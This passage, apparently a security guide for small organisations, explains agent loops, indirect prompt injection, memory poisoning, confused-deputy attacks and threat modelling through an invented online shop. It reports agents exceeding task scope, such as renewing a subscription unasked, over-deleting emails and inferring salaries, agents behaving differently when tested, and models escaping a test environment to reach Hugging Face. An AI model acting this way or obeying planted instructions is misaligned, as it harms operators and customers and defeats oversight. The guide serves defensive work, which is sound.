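# Securing a tool-using AI agent in a small organisation, from design to deployment

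## How a tool-using agent works and why its security differs from ordinary software

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A chatbot can only answer a customer's question, but an agent with the right connections can also look up the customer's order, issue a refund and send the confirmation. If an agent goes wrong, it may make a payment or delete a record, rather than just give a bad answer. Securing an agent means limiting the harm it can do when it is mistaken or deceived, while leaving it able to do useful work. In a small organisation, this work usually falls to someone who was hired for a different job.

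The term "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledges, but official descriptions agree on the parts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

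### One turn of the loop

Suppose a ten-person firm uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Each cycle starts with the context, which is all the text the model reads at that step. The harness assembles it from the firm's standing instructions, the user's request (to deal with this morning's invoices, say) and a description of each available tool. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a mailbox search, a database query, a payment or a shell command. The model reads the context and produces more text, part of which names a tool and fills in its arguments in a format the harness recognises. For example, it might request that a particular message from a supplier be opened. At this point the model has only written a request, and nothing has happened outside it.

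The harness then runs the call. It attaches a credential, such as a token that the mail service accepts as proof that the caller may read the firm's mailbox. The mail service checks the token and returns the message. The check is the same whether a person, a script or a model picked the message. The harness adds the message and the text of its attachment to the context, and the model reads the enlarged context and proposes the next call, perhaps a search for the matching purchase order. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reduces the cycle to four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, update the state. These steps repeat until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to go on.

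Twice in each cycle, data crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The first crossing happens when the model's text becomes an action. Dehghantanha advises treating the model there as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything runs. The second happens when text from outside joins the context, where it can affect every later step. The harness is a natural place for checks, but a buyer should not assume it has them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

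Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that connects agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic developed MCP and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. An MCP connection can give an agent more capabilities than the firm intended. For example, linking the ticketing system so that the agent can search tickets may also give it the tools to change them. OpenAI therefore advises treating every integration as a grant of capability.

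### Instructions and data share one channel

Databases once had a similar weakness, and the way engineers fixed it explains why agents are harder to fix. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into the text of a query. The database engine parses the combined string with no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor, so an entry with the right punctuation can be read as part of the command instead of as a value. This is called SQL injection, and it has let attackers read or alter entire databases through a single form field.

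The cure is the parameterised query. The program first sends the engine a query with a gap in it:

`SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The engine parses this and settles its structure (one table, one condition) before any supplier's name arrives. The name then arrives separately, and the engine compares it with the supplier column as a plain value. The engine never parses the name, so no sequence of characters in it can become a command, and nobody has to recognise a malicious entry. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the same pattern through other old vulnerabilities, including buffer overflows and the injection of scripts into web pages. In each case, attempts to spot bad input failed, and engineers then succeeded by separating data from commands structurally.

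That separation depends on a grammar that defines both commands and values, as SQL's does. English has no such grammar, and a language model does not parse its context into commands and values anyway. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the text so far. A harness can label a supplier's email as data, but the label is more text in the same stream, and the model may not give it the intended weight. In the post's example, a job candidate hides text addressed to the model in a CV, and a recruitment system that scores CVs gives it an approval it did not merit. This is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content that it reads while working.

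Developers can partly defend against planted instructions by filtering for suspicious text, training models to rank their operator's instructions above anything in a document, and marking outside content more clearly. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder but thinks it "very possible" that no complete cure will come. A different kind of model could overturn that judgement. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, not that they always fail. On either view, some planted instructions will get through, so a system designed today has to limit the harm they can do.

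### The agent chooses its actions at run time

The second difference, which exists even when nobody is attacking, is that an agent decides what to do based on what it finds. Conventional software follows paths its developers set, so a reviewer can read the code and list what it might do. OpenAI illustrates the consequence with an example in which an employee, a conventional program and an agent are each given the same invoice.

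The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay or ask. The program quickly applies the same fixed validation rules each time and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, and can adapt when some information is missing. All three reach the same result on a routine invoice. They differ when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and invoice processing will stall without it. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program has no rule for renewals and stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay.

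In this example, every individual check might pass even though nobody approved the contract. The vendor may be on the approved list, the amount may be below the limit, and the agent's credential is valid. A spending cap would therefore not have caught the error. OpenAI's remedy is to tie authority to the particular task and require independent approval for any new commitment.

Anthropic gives further cases in its reply to a US government consultation. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. An agent without access to email finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage. None of these agents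 was hacked and none exceeded its permissions. Anthropic offers the cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often such things happen. The older definition of a security incident, as something done "without lawful authority", does not cover them. By October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA had a term for part of what that definition leaves out. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that break the limits set on its task.

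Opinions differ on how much fixed rules can help here. The software trade group BSA told the same consultation that agents' variable behaviour makes them difficult to control with rule-based measures, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Other respondents, including the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some kinds of rule don't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. Listing every acceptable sequence of steps will fail, since the agent will find others, but a rule that blocks payments to new bank accounts works however the agent arrived at the payment. That rule would still have let the subscription through.

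### The agent acts with someone else's authority

An agent uses a credential to act at a bank or on a mail server with authority delegated by a person or an organisation. Anyone who can control what the agent does can use that authority too. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, because narrower access would cause friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send requests that the agent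 carries out with its own privileges, altering contracts and approving payments. The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look normal because every entry records a trusted agent doing something it had permission to do.

The usual fix for a confused deputy is to make the program check on whose behalf each request is made. If an agent's model performs that check, it is unreliable, because the requester's words and the owner's words sit in the same context. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting their privileges. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While the invoice agent is reading a supplier's email, it should be able to do no more than the supplier could. It might file the invoice, but a different component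 would have to release the money.

This is a strict form of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The principle goes back to a list that Saltzer and Schroeder drew up in 1975. It was easier to apply to the software of that time, because a program's steps, and so the permissions it required, were known in advance. An agent's permissions are partly a guess, and granting broad access saves trouble at first. Some users instead share their own credentials with the agent, so an agent that logs in as the finance manager can do whatever the finance manager can do. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, considers this widespread habit the most pressing threat to agent systems.

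### Memory carries influence into later sessions

An agent's context ends with the session unless the harness saves something. Many agents keep notes in memory, such as preferences, document summaries or methods that worked, and the harness loads these notes into later contexts. A false statement in the notes can shape the agent's actions for weeks. According to Anthropic, an attacker can plant misleading content in a document and let the agent save it to memory during routine work, or the agent can save its own wrong inference and treat it as settled from then on.

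In the invoice firm, this might be a note that a supplier has changed its bank details. Any scan of incoming mail took place the day the message arrived, but the payment goes out a month later. By then, the agent's context contains only the firm's own files and the agent's own note, and nothing in it looks foreign. Ordinary software also stores bad data, but it treats a wrong database entry as a value, whereas an agent can treat a sentence in its memory as an instruction. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it based this threat on its own research and testing, not on observed attacks, so how the attack works is better established than how often it happens.

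### What carries over from ordinary security

Existing security knowledge is still useful for securing agents. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, to which Anthropic, BSA and the OpenID Foundation replied. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, found wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting to deal satisfactorily with agents.

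The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent digest of more than 80 substantive replies, found the same preference for extending existing frameworks over building new ones. Many of the replies came from technology companies and their trade associations, which have reasons to prefer familiar rules, so this consensus reflects the views of interested experts and doesn't test whether the adapted principles work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who don't have that commercial interest, reach a similar view because AI systems are IT systems and face the same threats as the rest. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 that supports this view. The attacker had little skill and relied on commercial AI services, but reportedly got in with stolen credentials, on devices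 with weak passwords and no multi-factor login.

A small organisation still needs the same basic protections as it did before agents, which are installing software updates promptly, using multi-factor login and keeping backups. UKSPA, the UK's science park association, reports that from late April 2026 the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme fails any applicant that has not turned on multi-factor login where a cloud service offers it, and requires critical updates to be installed within 14 days of release. The consumer organisation Which? advises small businesses to back up core documents, emails and contacts automatically. NCSC's *Cyber security advice for small to medium sized organisations* offers a free toolkit for those starting from scratch.

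Each of these measures also helps protect an agent. Updates fix vulnerabilities in the machine and the harness the agent runs on. Multi-factor login makes it harder for a thief to take over a staff account and give the agent orders as a trusted user, but it doesn't protect an agent that is already logged in and reading a hostile email. Backups would let the user whose agent deleted too many messages recover them, provided the agent's own credential can't delete the backups too.

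## Choosing the task, the degree of autonomy and who runs the agent

A small organisation settles much of an agent's risk before design starts, when it chooses what the agent will do, how much it may do without a person, and whose machines it will run on. These choices are much easier to change during planning than after staff depend on the agent. A cautious choice can also remove the need for controls that nobody in the organisation has time to maintain.

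### Does the task need an agent?

The NCSC's May 2026 post *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*, reprinted by New Business, advises organisations to consider whether they could simplify a process, remove it or automate it in a lower-risk way. The joint guidance of 1 May 2026, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, also suggests cutting low-value processes. If the invoice firm pays the same few suppliers the same amounts each month, standing orders would do the job without the risk that a malicious email makes an agent pay someone else.

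A fixed script suits a task when someone can write down in advance what the inputs look like and what should happen to each, as when matching an invoice number and amount to a purchase order. If the script stops at an unmatched invoice, that may be annoying, but the person who handles it knows that no money has moved. Language models are more useful when the inputs vary too much for rules, for example when suppliers send scanned letters, spreadsheets and long, chatty emails.

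A firm may not need an agent to check invoices. A model with no tools can read each invoice once and return the supplier, amount and invoice number, and a script can compare those values with the purchase order. The model may still misread an amount or be misled by a fraudulent invoice, but it never chooses the next step, and the script checks its output against records that the supplier can't alter.

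The NCSC expects agents to bring the most benefit where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". Conventional software also tends to handle such tasks well, so the case for an agent is narrower than this advice suggests. An agent is best for work whose purpose stays the same but whose inputs vary, such as sorting enquiries or gathering documents for a meeting. The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, and OpenAI also asks whether anyone would notice the harm afterwards. Staff can soon find and fix a wrongly labelled email, but a wrong figure in a tax return might go unnoticed for a year.

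### Reading, drafting or acting

The NCSC addressed the subject again on 20 August 2026 in interim advice called *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, a central recommendation is to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs. The NCSC distinguishes three forms of supervision. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, and a human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent works without review.

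The harm each form allows depends on the most serious result an agent can bring about before another independent decision is required, which OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect. For the invoice agent, the options compare roughly as follows.

| Setting | What the invoice agent does | Most serious result before a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Finds invoices and answers questions about them | It leaks or misreports what it has read |
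| Drafts | Prepares a payment for a member of staff to enter | The same, since a bad draft moves no money |
| Acts with approval | Submits a payment after a person approves it | The same, if the agent can't bypass the approval |
| Acts under supervision | Pays while a member of staff monitors it | Every payment it completes before someone stops it |
| Acts alone | Pays overnight | Every payment that its credential and the bank's limits allow |

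Supervision without prior approval offers limited protection because, as the NCSC pointed out in May, an agent may act faster than a person can review its actions. It works best where actions are slow or easy to undo.

An agent that can only read can't delete a record, but it can still do harm, as Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a consultant's commentary on the August advice. An agent that sees private information, reads content from outside and can make outbound connections has everything it needs to leak what it reads. Fetching a web page can also trigger actions on the site, such as confirming a request or starting a password reset.

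Heaton thinks a list of approved destinations closes the leak, but it may only reduce it, since an approved file-sharing site can also receive stolen data. Removing one of the three ingredients is simpler. An agent that answers questions from the staff handbook doesn't need the web, and one that researches suppliers online doesn't need customer records.

Limiting an agent to drafting leaves a similar gap. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

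The agent's credential has to match whichever setting the firm chooses. If the firm tells an agent only to draft emails but gives it a token that can send them, the agent can still send emails despite the instruction. Some services don't offer a draft-only permission, in which case the agent can write its drafts in a separate document and a member of staff can copy them across.

### Where the agent runs

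On a supplier's platform, the supplier operates both the model and the harness. An organisation can instead run the harness on its own server, including one it rents, and call a supplier's model over the internet. A harness on a staff laptop works the same way, but it shares the machine with that person's files and logged-in accounts. In a hybrid arrangement, a supplier's harness accesses the organisation's systems through a connector installed there. The division of duties below largely follows OpenAI's guide.

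| Arrangement | Supplier's duties | Organisation's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's platform | Secure the service and its infrastructure; keep customers separate; protect any credentials it stores | Decide who may use the agent, which data and applications it may reach, and when a person must approve; check that the settings work |
| Organisation's own server | Run the model; protect the data sent to it | Secure and update the server and harness; manage credentials, access and network limits; keep logs |
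| Staff laptop | Run the model; protect the data sent to it | All the duties of a server, plus control over the files, programs and browser sessions the agent can reach |
| Hybrid | Secure the harness and any other parts it operates | Secure the connector and the machine it runs on; limit what requests through it can do |

In every arrangement, the organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI also warns that the supplier does not become responsible for a connector the customer manages just because the supplier's agent sent the request.

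For an organisation without technical staff, a supplier's platform is usually the most manageable choice. The organisation's remaining duties are mostly decisions about access, which it would have to make anyway. Running the agent on its own server makes sense only if someone will keep the server updated and check its logs. An agent is easiest to set up on a laptop but often hardest to contain there, because a local harness may run shell commands, change files and control the browser. If the finance manager is logged in to the bank in that browser, the agent may be able to use the session.

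### Questions for a supplier

Using a platform means trusting it with data, and a security certificate alone does not justify that trust. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a breach at Beacon, whose customer-record software serves more than 1,000 charities and other organisations. In August 2026 Beacon told its customers that someone had used compromised credentials to get in and had probably downloaded the whole customer database from backups. It advised them to assume that all their data had been taken. Beacon's website listed two security certifications, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. No agent was involved, but an agent platform may hold similar records as well as credentials for its customers' other systems.

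Heaton turns the NCSC's advice into questions about network access, identity, logs and shutdown. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence for small business*, written with New Zealand's cyber agency and an Australian small-business council and published in January 2026, adds checks on data and incidents. Together with points from OpenAI's guide, they give a small organisation these questions to ask:

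- What can the agent reach over the network, and can we restrict it to a list?
- Whose identity does the agent use, and can it have an account of its own?
- What do you log, and can we see it?
- How do we stop the agent, and does stopping it also cancel the access it already holds?
- What data do you collect, where do you keep it, and who owns it?
- Do you train models on our data, and does the answer depend on our settings or subscription?
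- Which other companies' tools or services do you rely on?
- Will you tell us before an update gives the agent new abilities?
- If someone breaks in, how soon will you notice and tell us?

A slightly different version of the last question appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a one-page guide that tells small businesses what to ask whoever looks after their websites. It advises them to consider leaving companies that hold their data and don't take security seriously. A ten-person firm can rarely negotiate a supplier's terms, but it can switch suppliers. It can also give a supplier less data in the first place, which limits its possible losses, since Beacon's customers could lose only what they had stored there.

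### What small organisations lack

The January guide attributes small businesses' weak data security and governance to limited resources and technical expertise, but gives no figures for how many businesses are affected. These limits affect agents in a few ways.

A small organisation has few people to share responsibility for an agent. The NCSC wants an organisation to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A large company can give these jobs to different people, but in the invoice firm the office manager may end up with all five, and would then be approving access for a system they set up and want to see succeed. The firm could at least have a second person approve any increase in access and learn how to turn the agent off, which would also provide cover when the manager is on holiday.

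In a small firm, the person who installs the agent may use the same account for everyday work and for administering the firm's email and files. If they connect the agent through that account, the agent may be able to create users or reset passwords, which it doesn't need to do to handle invoices. Keeping a separate account only for administration prevents this at little cost.

Small firms also tend to have only one copy of each system. A larger company can try out an agent on a test copy of its accounts software, but a small firm's first experiment may run on its real books. For early trials, a spare mailbox of made-up invoices is a reasonable substitute, though it won't reproduce every oddity of real post. Turner reports another NCSC suggestion that suits a small team, which is to run early experiments in office hours, when people can intervene, before letting the agent work at night or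 at weekends.

The NCSC's May post also sets a minimum standard for deployment. The organisation must be able to understand, monitor and contain the agent's actions. A small firm that falls short could buy monitoring software, but someone would still have to read the alerts, so giving the agent less to do is often better.

### The official guidance and OpenAI's view

None of the main documents quite fits a small organisation that wants to use an agent. The January guide is for small businesses, but it covers chatbots and other cloud AI tools, and its nine-point checklist deals mainly with data, suppliers and staff training. The joint guidance covers agents in depth, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) labels it as being for large organisations and government. Some of its measures, such as several independent monitoring systems that check one another, are unrealistic for an organisation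 of ten people.

The August advice comes closer. ICAEW describes it as meant for organisations of all sizes, although its main audience is people building environments for highly autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. That guidance does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

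The documents also disagree about how strictly to limit agents. The joint guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out much of what a small firm might want. Almost any business inbox contains personal details and contracts, so even an agent that only sorts email would have broad access to sensitive data.

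The agencies' reasons are that standards are immature, security tools have gaps and agents behave unpredictably. They add that current evaluations can give different results after minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Some agents may also behave differently when being tested. Until standards, tools and evaluations improve, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

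OpenAI recommends starting with a clear purpose and narrow access, then considering wider capabilities as evidence grows that the limits work. Its main reason is that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards tools that nobody oversees. For example, a firm that bans an email agent may find that someone has connected a personal one. OpenAI sells models and agent services, so it gains when customers give agents more to do. It also wrote its guide for heads of security, who have teams to gather the evidence. The agencies have no product to sell, but they also don't bear the consequences when a cautious firm leaves work undone.

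In practice the two positions are closer than they seem. The joint guidance itself recommends deploying in phases and increasing autonomy under continuous evaluation. In a July statement addressed to small and medium businesses as well as larger organisations, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding as confidence and assurance grow. The remaining dispute is over whether an organisation can gather good enough evidence to expand.

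OpenAI's argument is good here because it relies on evidence about the limits rather than the agent's character. Checking that the bank refuses payments to unapproved accounts is much easier than predicting whether an agent will ever attempt one. But limits can fail too, as they did in the OpenAI case that the July statement concerned. OpenAI's models were being tested for hacking ability with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. They got out of the test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. An invoice agent with normal safeguards is far less likely to do this. Still, OpenAI misjudged a boundary despite its expertise, so a small firm should be cautious about relying on its own limits.

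The agencies' rule is therefore the better starting point for a small organisation. OpenAI's approach is a reasonable way to relax that rule, one permission at a time, where the firm can test the limit itself. The invoice agent might begin by reading a mailbox used only for invoices and drafting entries for a person to check. Later it might file matched invoices on its own, since anyone can inspect and reverse the filing. But months of accurate drafts would not justify letting it add new payees, because perhaps nobody tried to deceive it during that time.

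## Building the threat model, with a worked example

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, what person or accident could cause it, and what limits the harm. A small organisation can usually fit one on two or three pages. The best time to write it is before anyone connects the agent to real accounts. The writers often find that the agent doesn't need some tool or permission, which is easy to leave out at that stage.

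The procedure below largely follows OpenAI's guide.

1. List the assets, meaning anything whose loss or misuse would hurt the organisation or its customers.
2. List every input the agent reads and who can write to it.
3. List each tool, with its effect and what its credential allows.
4. Trace each path from an input that outsiders can write to, through the agent, to a serious effect.
5. For each path, name the independent boundary that stops it.
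6. Record an owner and the changes that trigger a new review.

The worked example is an invented online shop that sells kitchenware and has twelve staff. It receives about 80 support tickets a day, many about plates broken in the post. It has 30,000 customers on file and takes £50,000 a month. The shop wants an agent to read each ticket, look up the order, reply to the customer and issue a refund where its policy allows one. Nobody there works in security, so the support manager writes the threat model.

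### Assets and inputs

The shop's obvious assets are its money and its customers' names, addresses and order histories. The manager adds the keys that the agent's tools use, and the ticket and order records themselves. The shop's email address is also an asset, because customers trust messages from it and a stranger who could send from it could defraud them.

The list of inputs takes more thought. Dehghantanha's five classes of attacker help to complete it: outsiders who talk to the agent, people who plant content for it to read, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and compromised outside services. The shop's list looks like this.

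| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Tickets and their attachments | Anyone on the internet |
| Names and delivery notes in order records | Any customer, at checkout |
| Parcel tracking updates | The courier, or anyone who breaks into its systems |
| The refund policy | All twelve staff and a freelance web designer |
| Descriptions of the tools | The supplier of each connector |
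| The agent's memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone above |
| Standing instructions | The support manager |

The delivery notes are easy to miss because they come from the shop's own database. The fields that match payments to orders are reliable because the shop's software wrote them, but customers type the delivery notes and can type anything. The manager therefore has to judge each field by who wrote it, regardless of where it is stored.

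Two rows lead to changes straight away. The designer finished work last year and has no reason to edit the refund policy, so the manager removes the designer's access to it. The agent can handle each ticket without remembering earlier ones, so the manager turns off its memory.

Tool descriptions are on the list because the model reads them too. Josh Beck of the software company SAS suggests separating tools that only need parameters, such as an order number, from tools that also send the model instructions on how to use them. He marks the tools that send instructions in red on the system diagram, because whoever writes those instructions can influence the agent. The shop's order lookup needs no explanation, but its helpdesk connector comes with several paragraphs of instructions from the supplier, so the connector is marked in red.

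### Tools and their credentials

For each tool, the manager writes down the effect the shop wants and then checks what else the credential permits.

| Tool | Effect the shop wants | What the credential also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Open one ticket | Export or delete every ticket |
| Order lookup | Find the customer's order | Read every customer's record; change orders and prices |
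| Reply | Answer the customer | Send to any address as the shop |
| Refund | Return the price of a broken item | Refund any order from the past six months in full |

The right-hand column shows what the agent is able to do, regardless of its instructions. OpenAI recommends asking what an attacker could do with each token after stealing it, and the same question applies to an agent that misuses the token. The manager can replace the ticket and order keys with read-only versions in a few minutes. The mail and payment services may not offer keys with narrower permissions, in which case a small program between the agent and the service has to enforce the limits.

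### From a ticket to a loss

Dehghantanha draws each attack as a graph, with arrows from the attacker's content through the stages of the agent's work to the damage, and marks the arrows where a defence could break the chain. The shop only needs a line of text per path. In the most worrying path, a stranger's ticket enters the context, the model looks up a different customer, that customer's address enters the context, and the model includes it in the reply to the stranger.

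To find the boundary on a path, the manager should assume, as Dehghantanha advises, that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model. The manager can then imagine the attacker typing the tool calls directly. Whatever would still stop the attacker is an independent boundary. A standing instruction never to discuss other customers fails this test because it works only if the model obeys it. A second model that reviews the first one's actions may help, but OpenAI warns against relying on such an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

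For the shop, the results are as follows.

| Path | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A ticket leads the agent to disclose another customer's order | The lookup program returns only orders under the ticket sender's address |
| A ticket leads the agent to email other customers | The reply program sends only to that same address |
| A ticket leads to a large refund | The refund program sends anything over £40 to a person |
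| A delivery note has one of these effects weeks after checkout | The same checks |
| A connector update lets the agent delete tickets | The agent's key is read-only |
| The agent misreads the policy and refunds too freely | The refund program allows ten refunds a day |
| The agent repeats the same step all night | The model supplier's spending limit |

The lookup and reply checks depend on each other. Someone can forge the sender's address on an email, so a lookup tied to that address could return a stranger's order. The reply would still go to the real customer, who might be confused by it, but the forger wouldn't see the order. If the agent could choose where to send its reply, the lookup check would protect much less.

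The delivery note shows why a boundary near the point where an action takes effect is more useful than a filter on incoming tickets. The note never passes through the ticket system, so a filter there would miss it. The refund program can refuse a £200 refund whatever prompted the request.

Some attack paths don't start with a customer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises that component, uses account functions that should need a new check each time, and then reaches the neighbouring agents for billing and refunds. In the shop, the equivalent attack might come through the helpdesk connector, so the refund program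 should check every request when it arrives, whichever component sent it.

Once the boundaries are on paper, the manager can try to break them. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Christian Schneider, 2026), a guide based on his own security reviews, recommends asking what happens if someone bypasses, misconfigures or adapts to each control. These questions reveal two faults in the shop's plan. If the £40 cap applies to each refund separately, the agent could return £120 on one order in three parts, so the cap has to cover all refunds on an order. And if the refund program crashes, refunds must stop instead of going straight to the payment service.

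### Calculating the maximum completed effect

Simple arithmetic often gives the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious result the agent can cause before another independent decision. Six months of orders at £50,000 a month come to £300,000. Before the shop adds any controls, the agent could refund all of it, or as much as the payment account covers, without anyone's approval. The payment service returns money only to the card that paid, which makes theft harder but doesn't reduce the shop's loss.

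With a cap of £40 and a limit of ten refunds a day, the agent can refund at most:

`£40 × 10 = £400 a day`

The daily limit renews itself without anyone deciding anything, so the total depends on how often a person looks:

`maximum loss = £400 × days between checks`

If someone checks the refunds every morning, the agent can issue at most £400 in refunds between checks. Over a weekend without checks, from Friday morning to Monday morning, the maximum is £1,200, and over a two-week Christmas closure it is £5,600. If the refund counter resets at midnight, however, the agent could issue ten refunds just before and ten just after, for a total of £800 between two morning checks. Counting refunds over a rolling 24-hour period prevents this.

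The same comparison works for the other tools, although the results aren't all in pounds.

| Tool | Worst result before controls | Worst result after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | £300,000 | £400, with a check every day |
| Order lookup | 30,000 customers' records | One customer's record per ticket |
| Reply | Fraudulent messages to every customer | A wrong or harmful message to each ticket's sender |
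| Ticket reader | Every ticket gone | No tickets gone; the agent may misread one |

A shop with no history of running agents can't estimate how likely an attack is, but it doesn't need to for these figures. They are correct only if the controls work. If a cap has been set in a settings page but never tested, the true figure might still be £300,000.

OpenAI defines an agent's reachable surface as everything it can read, change or contact, and its blast radius as the harm still possible despite all enforced controls. For the shop, the blast radius includes the £400, rude replies, false promises to customers, a bill from the model supplier up to the spending limit, and the staff time needed to put things right. The shop can compare designs by their maximum completed effect, which is the worst single item, but it must be ready to deal with everything in the blast radius.

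Whether a harm can be undone can matter more than how much money it loses. The shop can absorb a £400 loss, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. If it followed the government agencies' advice to consider reversibility as well as impact, it would put the lookup check ahead of the refund cap, even though the cap prevents a larger estimated financial loss.

The limits can also delay legitimate refunds. If the shop normally makes about six small refunds a day, a daily limit of ten leaves some room. But if the courier drops a crate, 25 customers may be owed refunds, and 15 of them will have to wait for a member of staff. An attacker could cause similar delays by deliberately using up the day's allowance. Both risks are acceptable here because the remaining refunds go to the staff who handle them now.

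### The combination test

Tools that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Heaton describes the same three ingredients for a leak.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported this kind of leak, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The suppliers mostly fixed it by blocking the channel that carried data out. A user who connects tools from several suppliers has nobody to do this for them, and the channel can be hard to spot. For example, a tool that loads an image from the web can send data out in the address it requests.

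He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the test is based on what the agent can do, regardless of any filter.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

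- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developers must find another reliable way to validate them.

The main difference is in property C. Willison's version concerns stolen data, while Meta's also covers an agent that changes a record or moves money. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*, but he soon noticed a problem, which he repeated on a discussion forum as simonw (2025). The rule treats A and C together as safe, although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. In the shop, an agent that could read tickets and issue refunds, but not see customer records, might seem to pass. But a payment system is arguably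 a "sensitive system" under B, which would give the agent all three properties. The shop should read B that way, because otherwise an agent that strangers could trick into giving away money would pass.

The shop can't remove A, because support tickets come from strangers. Without B, the agent could answer general questions but couldn't tell customers where their parcels are. Having a person approve every reply would restrict C, but someone would have to read 80 replies a day.

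Tying the lookup and the reply to one customer is a narrower solution. The agent still sees private data, but it can send the data only to the person it concerns. This works only if each ticket gets a fresh context. If the agent handled the day's tickets in one session, the address from the third ticket would still be in its context when it read a hostile fourth ticket. Its reply to the fourth sender could then include that address, even though the lookup program had worked correctly both times.

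Refunds are harder to reconcile with the rule. The refund program can confirm that the order exists, belongs to the ticket's sender, arrived recently and has had no earlier refund, but not that the plate broke. Meta's rule, read strictly, would therefore require a person to approve every refund, which would take a few minutes a day at six refunds a day. The shop might well do this for the first few months. If it later lets the agent make small refunds alone, it is accepting the risk of losing up to £400 a day to save those minutes, and the threat model should record that choice.

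### Accidents without an attacker

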